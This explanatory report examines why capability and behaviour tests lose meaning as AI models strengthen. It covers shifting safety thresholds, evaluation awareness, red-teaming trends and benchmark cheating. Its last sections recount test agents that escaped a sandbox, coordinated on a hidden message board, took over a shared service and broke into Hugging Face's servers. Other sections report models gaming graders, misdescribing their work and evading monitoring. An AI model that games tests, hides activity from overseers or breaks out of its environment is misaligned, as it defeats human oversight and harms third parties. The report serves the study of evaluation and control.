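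Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, but considered the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals.

### Judging models by their work

By July, Opus 5 beat the top human performance level on all but two of the old research tasks, and Anthropic published the scores only for comparison. Even the remaining two tasks had become hard to interpret. On forecasting, Opus 5 missed the reference score that the older and generally weaker Opus 4.7 had beaten.

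Anthropic now relied on two other kinds of evidence. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their work, and it didn't seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The company also looked at the pace of its progress, using an index that combines dozens of benchmarks and some internal measures of productivity. It found AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, more in engineering than in research judgement, but hadn't doubled the overall pace of progress.

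In some ways, watching a model do the job is better evidence than any proxy, because nobody has to assume that success at one task implies success at another. But it is much harder for outsiders to check an impression of how close a model is to replacing senior staff than to check that 449 is more than 300. The people forming that impression work for the company that wants to release the model, and the company publishes only some of its productivity figures, for competitive reasons. This evidence also comes late, since staff can report only on a model they are already using, and some of the risks come from that internal use.

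### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of its safety framework, took effect on 24 February, in the same month as the Opus 4.6 decision. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a page updated on 2 December.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had already dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024, because they might miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real danger called for. Instead, it required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

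Anthropic admitted at the time that it had never explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Version 3.0 went further by calling for a strong argument that the risk is low, whereas earlier versions had defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. In the new policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its argument in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach has a weakness, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

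The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be right, but it doesn't depend on whether models have outgrown the tests. A company could give up fixed tests and still promise to stop if it couldn't make a convincing case for safety.

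The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, partly by arguing that some old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also thought that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

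Anthropic has also changed the research threshold. Its current policy no longer uses the entry-level researcher as the standard, and a model now crosses the threshold in one of two ways. The first is being able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic defines this acceleration as twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI.

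Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition, and researchers who got twice as much done wouldn't necessarily meet it. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of progress in one would then require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

It is partly true that Anthropic raised its threshold just as its models reached it, since the new threshold is clearly higher than the old one. But the old threshold mainly served to trigger a case about sabotage, and the current policy covers sabotage under a separate heading, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic says this heading applies to Opus 5, so the sabotage analysis continues under the new policy.

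Anthropic announced in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, although no model had passed a test for it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

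Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before release, also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting readers about this threshold.

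A forecast avoids one defect of rule-out tests, because the company can act before a model has the capability. But outsiders have even less to check, and the company is also free to forecast that no model will cross the threshold.

### Biology: from no measurable help to precaution

Two studies in early 2024 tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, reports an experiment in which small teams planned an attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

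OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

It was reasonable to say that nobody had found the models of 2023 to be of significant help in making bioweapons, but some commentators went further and concluded that worries about AI and bioweapons were overblown. OpenAI's study had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and neither study could measure how much help later models would give.

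In 2025, developers began adding stronger safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. Anthropic did this in May when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse. In a small company trial, people using Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a bioweapon as people with only the internet, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for those protections. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same approach to hacking risks for GPT-5.3-Codex.

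Google's framework sets alert levels below its critical thresholds, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model was still short of the critical threshold, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This approach is sensible if Google knows roughly how far apart the two levels are. Anthropic had dropped its sixfold buffer because it couldn't work out the equivalent distance.

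Precaution is relatively easy when the safeguards already exist. It is harder at the research threshold, because Anthropic recommends that a developer who crosses that threshold have security good enough to stop most attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research but doesn't promise to reach that level. A developer that can't yet provide the safeguards has an incentive to keep arguing that its model is below the threshold.

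Later trials found that language models helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them.

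The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Treating it as reassurance about late-2026 models would repeat the mistake people made with the 2024 studies.

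Anthropic's trials with Opus 4.6 support the same conclusion. Anthropic gave molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows, and those using a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But the expert graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

In another trial, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Fewer critical errors meant a more dangerous model, and Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 errors, out of 18 possible, as an important signal. It lowered that threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts, saying this better reflected the difficulty of physical laboratory work. The change made no difference in this case, although moving a threshold as models approach it looks suspicious. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged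 6.6 errors and those written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, both above the original threshold. The two averages are only loosely comparable because the Opus 4.5 participants had an extra day.

Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide the crossing of an important threshold, because each change is gradual. Anthropic worried about this "frog-boiling effect". On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and Opus 4.5 scored 52%, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset. Each step up looks modest, although the models had passed the human score long before. Anthropic didn't treat these results as strong evidence in either direction.

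High scores can also exaggerate the danger. Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic then asked each model to run a protein-design project on its own, with 24 hours, a budget of $10,000 and a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts and kept getting stuck checking its own work. In one attempt it abandoned part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

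There were only three runs, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. Better instructions might fix the problem. Still, anyone who had seen only the test scores would have overestimated what Opus 5 could do unaided, and would have had no reason to expect that Mythos 5 would finish the job.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws use another kind of fixed threshold, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. The European threshold is just below the training total that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

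Over time, a fixed computation threshold can cover too many models and also miss capable ones. As chips get cheaper and training runs get larger, it covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2024 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ by September 2026, which is below both thresholds. Models can also gain ability by reasoning for longer before they answer, and none of that computation counts towards the training total.

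Training compute has two advantages over capability tests: developers can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, but shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold and can also designate models that fall below it. California requires a state agency to review the state's definition every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but changing the threshold would take a new law.

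## Do behaviour tests and red teaming measure the same thing on stronger models?

It is usually easy to see when models have outgrown a capability test, because their scores bunch together near the top. It is harder to see with a behaviour test, because good scores are what the developer hopes for, and they look the same whether or not the test still works.

### Three causes of the same pass

A model can pass a behaviour test because it is unable to misbehave, because it is disposed not to, or because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The mix of causes can change as models become more capable, even if the pass rate stays the same.

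Let a be the chance that a model is able to carry out the misbehaviour in a given trial, m the chance that it does so if it is able and takes the situation to be real, and r the chance that it recognises the test. Suppose that it always behaves well in tests it recognises and never mistakes real use for a test. It then misbehaves in a fraction a × m × (1 − r) of test trials and a × m of similar situations in real use. With these invented numbers, three very different models get the same test result.

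| Model | Able (a) | Inclined (m) | Recognises the test (r) | Misbehaves in the test | Misbehaves in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unable | 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Well disposed | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Test-aware | 100% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

More trials wouldn't help testers tell these models apart. The test-aware model misbehaves ten times as often in use as in the test. The model that is mostly unable to misbehave is as safe as the well-disposed one for now, but a successor with the same inclination and full ability would misbehave half the time.

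Real models don't follow these assumptions exactly. They sometimes misbehave even when they recognise that they are being tested, and they can mistake a real system for a simulated one, as happened in some of Anthropic's security incidents of 2026.

A model's inability to complete tasks can greatly affect its safety scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) re-ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes, so a model that tries and fails gets credit for being safe. Among the 18 models with results on all three of the main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1. Inability can't fully explain the scores, because the equally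 weak Mistral-Nemo scored only 0.35.

Another benchmark, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting all its unusable outputs as safe would raise its score to 74%, and counting them all as failures would lower it to 12%. The more capable o3-mini gave usable output every time, so it scores 87% under all three rules. The rule for scoring unusable output can therefore greatly change how safe a weak model looks without affecting a strong model's score.

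### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make a model look less able on a capability test or safer on a behaviour test, as O’Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. Testers therefore want to know how often a model recognises a test, and separately how much its behaviour changes when it does.

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to ask it, or to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Both methods miss any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Researchers can use a probe to look for this in the network's internal activity. They build pairs of prompts, one labelled as a test and the other as ordinary use, and record the activity that each produces. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction, and they score new prompts by how far their activity lies along it.

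The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) used probes to measure this awareness in 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The probes worked better on larger models. The researchers described the rise as a power law and thought it could help forecast the awareness of future models. But they left out the Qwen family, which didn't show the same rise, citing reports that those models had already seen benchmark questions.

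Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including Qwen models, with more sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test items, but couldn't rule out a looser familiarity with discussions of AI testing.

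A successful probe shows that the network contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model may not use it. Manek also asked each model directly to classify 400 items, half of them tests. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model had the best probe result in its family but got only 47.5% right, slightly worse than guessing. The smallest Gemma model got 77% right, and the largest got 51%. These results are hard to reconcile with a general law that awareness grows with size. All the models are also far weaker than the ones developers now release, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest current models.

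Size may instead affect how models recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models of up to 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones relied on the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation it described. If this holds for much larger models, making a prompt look less like an exam will help with weak models but do little for strong ones, and testers would have to make the whole situation believable to the strong ones.

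### Newer generations recognise more tests

The evidence that awareness is increasing is stronger across generations of leading models, or across stages in the training of a single model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that reasoning about being tested increased during the capability training of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. Schoen works at Apollo Research, a safety lab, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI.

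*你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that o3 became more likely to say explicitly that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model follows its developers' intentions. It said so in 2% of cases in these tests at the start of one stretch of training and 20.6% by the end. The model didn't get larger over that stretch, and it hadn't yet had safety training.

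Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the research lab Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model rates the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. According to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for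 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

On a plain reading, awareness shaped what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of its audits. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap, because the same figure could fit an accurate audit or a badly misleading one.

In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and adapt their answers. This comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by the technology site The Decoder. It adds that, besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

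### What recognition does to a score

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' success rates in tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. The decisions arose in long tasks, when an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to choose what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model that recognises a safety test to behave better there than elsewhere.

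Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true objective or a false one changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

An agent that meets a warning during a test might conclude that the test measures persistence, ignore the warning and fail, even though it might have stopped during ordinary work. A more capable model might guess the test's purpose correctly and pass. Scores would then improve from one generation to the next without any change in how the models behave with real users. For testers, this is nearly as bad as a model that hides its faults, because in both cases the score depends on the model's guess about the test.

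The article by 钟 describes an OpenAI experiment from July 2026 that supports this worry. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of training and trained two copies of each on documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then do a job that required it. Whether the later versions kept their promise depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewarded. A good honesty score from such a model may show only that it has worked out that its grader rewards honesty.

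A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that mentioning a test can change a model's behaviour. peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Telling the models at the start that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave reduced the rate of shortcuts from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for the newer Fable 5.2.

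The Fable 5.2 result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changed little. But peralice's added line also roughly reveals the test's purpose, and that kind of information did make a difference in Hsu and Arnesen's study. In addition, peralice's experiment tried only one added line on one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Fable 5.2 takes shortcuts 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 in the version without the extra line, and 46 points less often in the version with it. A developer using the second, more obvious test would see twice as much progress.

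### Red teaming by testers who stay the same

A red team that succeeds less often against each new model may be facing safer models, or may simply be falling behind them.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this with AI attackers, whose general ability is fairly easy to measure. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would not refuse to act as attackers. They then tested more than 600 pairings of attackers with 29 target models, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each pairing, the attacker tried to persuade the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four automated methods modelled on human red teaming, with up to 25 attempts per request. The analysis used the success rate of the best method for each pair.

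The researchers measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to break. For a given target, success depended most on the gap between its ability and the attacker's. Success fell gradually as the target approached the strongest attacker's ability and quickly once the target surpassed it.

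Their formula converts each exam score x, written as a fraction, to logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]. This scale stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The attack success rate S for a typical target is then

logit(S) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assume a fixed exam score of 89.8% for human red teamers. The formula then gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the humans, and 11% against one that scores 95%. Near a perfect score, the forecast depends heavily on a few exam questions. Raising the target's score from 95% to 98% cuts the forecast from 11% to 2%.

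Suppose a developer reports that its red team's success rate has dropped from 64% to 11%. Some of that improvement may be real, because more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user intends. But the formula predicts the same drop if the models became more capable while the red team's skill stayed the same. If the attackers had improved as much as the target on the formula's scale, the predicted success rate wouldn't have changed.

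Whether this distinction matters depends on who might attack the model. If the likely attackers are no more skilled than the red team, a lower success rate means real protection, whatever caused it. It is much less reassuring if attackers can use a stronger AI model. An unchanged target can also become less safe after testing if someone releases a model that is better at attacking it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

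Safety training can also matter more than the gap in ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training. But the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of their robustness came with a loss of usefulness. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

The forecast for human red teamers is an extrapolation, since every attacker in the study was an AI. People can learn from one success and reuse the idea elsewhere, and they can use AI tools. Better attack methods also let attackers in the study succeed across a wider capability gap. So the results don't show that human red teaming must fail against strong models. They do give good reason to doubt that a falling success rate means a model is safer when the developer hasn't said whether the red team and its tools improved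 too.

### An unstable link between capability and misbehaviour

Researchers can also check what a behaviour test measures by comparing its scores with other measurements, as Wang and colleagues did in their benchmark audit. They combined two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score. To measure misbehaviour, they gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and counted how often it avoided doing so.

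They compared the models' rankings on capability and good behaviour using a rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Among the original 21 models, the correlation was −0.45, so more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more. The researchers added 19 models in July 2026. The correlation was +0.07 among these and −0.16 among all 40.

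The data don't establish that developers have fixed the problem in newer models. The 95% interval for the change in correlation between the original 21 models and all 40 runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. The original correlation was itself uncertain, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09. An earlier pattern in the audit had already disappeared when more models were added. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

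The relationship also seems to differ between developers. Among Anthropic and OpenAI models, the more capable ones tended to behave better (correlations of +0.71 and +0.59), but among Qwen and Mistral models they tended to behave worse (−0.90 and −1.00). These figures come from only four to eight models per company. Still, adding models from a different mix of companies could change the overall result. Wang and colleagues tried matching the original mix and still got a correlation of only about −0.17, so the mix alone doesn't explain the change.

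An unstable correlation makes an individual score harder to interpret. A good score from a very capable model would be notable if the −0.45 correlation were reliable, because testers would expect such a model to do badly. If the true correlation is close to zero, they have no reason to expect that. Someone who learned to interpret the test on the first 21 models could easily read too much into a good score from the next one.

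If the relationship did change, the test may also be measuring different things in different models. An older model might avoid blackmail because it doesn't notice the opportunity, while a newer one might avoid it because of better training or because it recognises that the story is fictional. The audit can't separate these explanations, but it does show that capability alone is a poor guide to behaviour. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, Grok-4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%, although the three models have similar capability scores.

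The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a test appears to track capability. In R-Judge, another benchmark in the audit, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at +0.76 with MMLU results, while the share of harmless records that models correctly identified correlated at only +0.16. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with valid results.

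### When newer models score better

One objection is that newer models often behave better in these tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The developers are trying to reduce cheating, so at least some of this improvement is probably real.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. Earlier in 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR couldn't reliably measure the model's ability, because its estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

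A model can also have a low cheating rate because the test misses some of its cheating. In peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. At first peralice thought even Fable 5.2's remaining cases were grading errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited flaws in a benchmark task that nobody had set up as a trap. Peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

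If an improvement is real, it should also appear in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. Lower rates in newer models doing similar work would be much better evidence of improvement than a higher score on a familiar test. This measurement would still miss anything the monitors failed to detect.

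More realistic tests would also help, if the improvement survives in them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in this test considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than they did with a standard tool. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulated research work to study whether four models would sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could distinguish tests from real deployment. Measuring both is sensible, because the absence of sabotage is much stronger evidence of good disposition when the model can't identify the test.

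Testers would also need to show that the model was able to misbehave. For example, they could instruct it to carry out the harmful action in a sealed copy of the test and check that it succeeds. For red teaming, they could similarly use attackers that have improved along with the target. If these attackers succeed less often even though the gap in ability between them and the target hasn't grown, better safeguards are a much more likely explanation.

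The most direct approach is to suppress a model's internal sense of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. Misbehaviour rose moderately but stayed below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to system card passages quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. This suggests at least part of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 was real.

Interfering with a network can make a model less capable, which could raise or lower its rate of misbehaviour for unrelated reasons. Anthropic therefore compared the results with the effects of random interventions, although these may not damage performance to the same degree. According to the discussion on Ivanov's page, Anthropic didn't repeat all its alignment tests this way. Ivanov notes that Apollo Research, an outside group that tried to assess Opus 4.6, cited the model's awareness of tests as a reason it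 couldn't properly judge the model's alignment.

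## What happened when established test environments met stronger models?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models they were testing had attacked real computer systems. The testers wanted to measure hacking ability, so they had switched off the safeguards that normally block it. Most relied on the test environment to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Their accounts of what went wrong show much of what they had assumed a model would do in that position.

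### OpenAI's sandbox and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. In July, OpenAI was running the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents.

Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off part of a computer with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service. OpenAI lists the risks these controls addressed: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network activity. It had balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The controls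 suit a program that might connect to the wrong place, but the list doesn't mention a program that attacks the shared service itself, which is what happened.

The first sign came during training on 8 May, when an agent with a task it couldn't complete offline tried to attack the service and failed. Within days, agents were using the service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

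On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked out the service late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses, removed shared credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July.

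Within about a day, agents had regained internet access through a different weakness. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it recognised that its agents were probably responsible.

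### The decisions of 27 June and 7 July

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from this delay that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the days of the intrusion, but the monitoring had worked on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the staff who received the alert let the run continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alert traced to ExploitGym may have seemed like part of the exercise. But the responders had already seen agents talking to each other and moving through the network, neither of which the tasks required.

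The decision to resume on 7 July is better evidence of the company's assumptions, because by then responders knew that test agents had taken control of the service. They repaired the flaws that the agents had used, which would have been enough if those flaws were the whole problem, but the agents remained just as likely to look for new ones. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available, and the model found new ways to get both.

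Poor communication also played a part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen it in late May and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. A company can fail to pass on a warning about any kind of software, so this failure is weak evidence that the staff had grown used to weaker models. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

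The only account of why the run continued comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigation didn't cover how the company handled the incident. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), deals mostly with 7 to 13 July.

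### Why the safeguards fell short

According to OpenAI, security failed because agents in separate runs coordinated unexpectedly, exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and found indirect routes through the network. Cutting off direct internet access wasn't enough because agents could reach and exploit other systems that had it.

The coordination undermined a basic assumption of testing, that each run is a separate trial. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. An estimate of one agent's abilities would therefore have understated what the environment had to contain.

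OpenAI also traces the behaviour to some training tasks in which agents had earned rewards by probing or exploiting their surroundings, which made them more likely to do so again. Finding an unintended way to score well is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's later review found that such probing had become more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Hard tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

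OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination seems less rare than OpenAI suggests, because more than a fifth of the tasks had no known solution, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company expanded the system after the incident, with the benefit of hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

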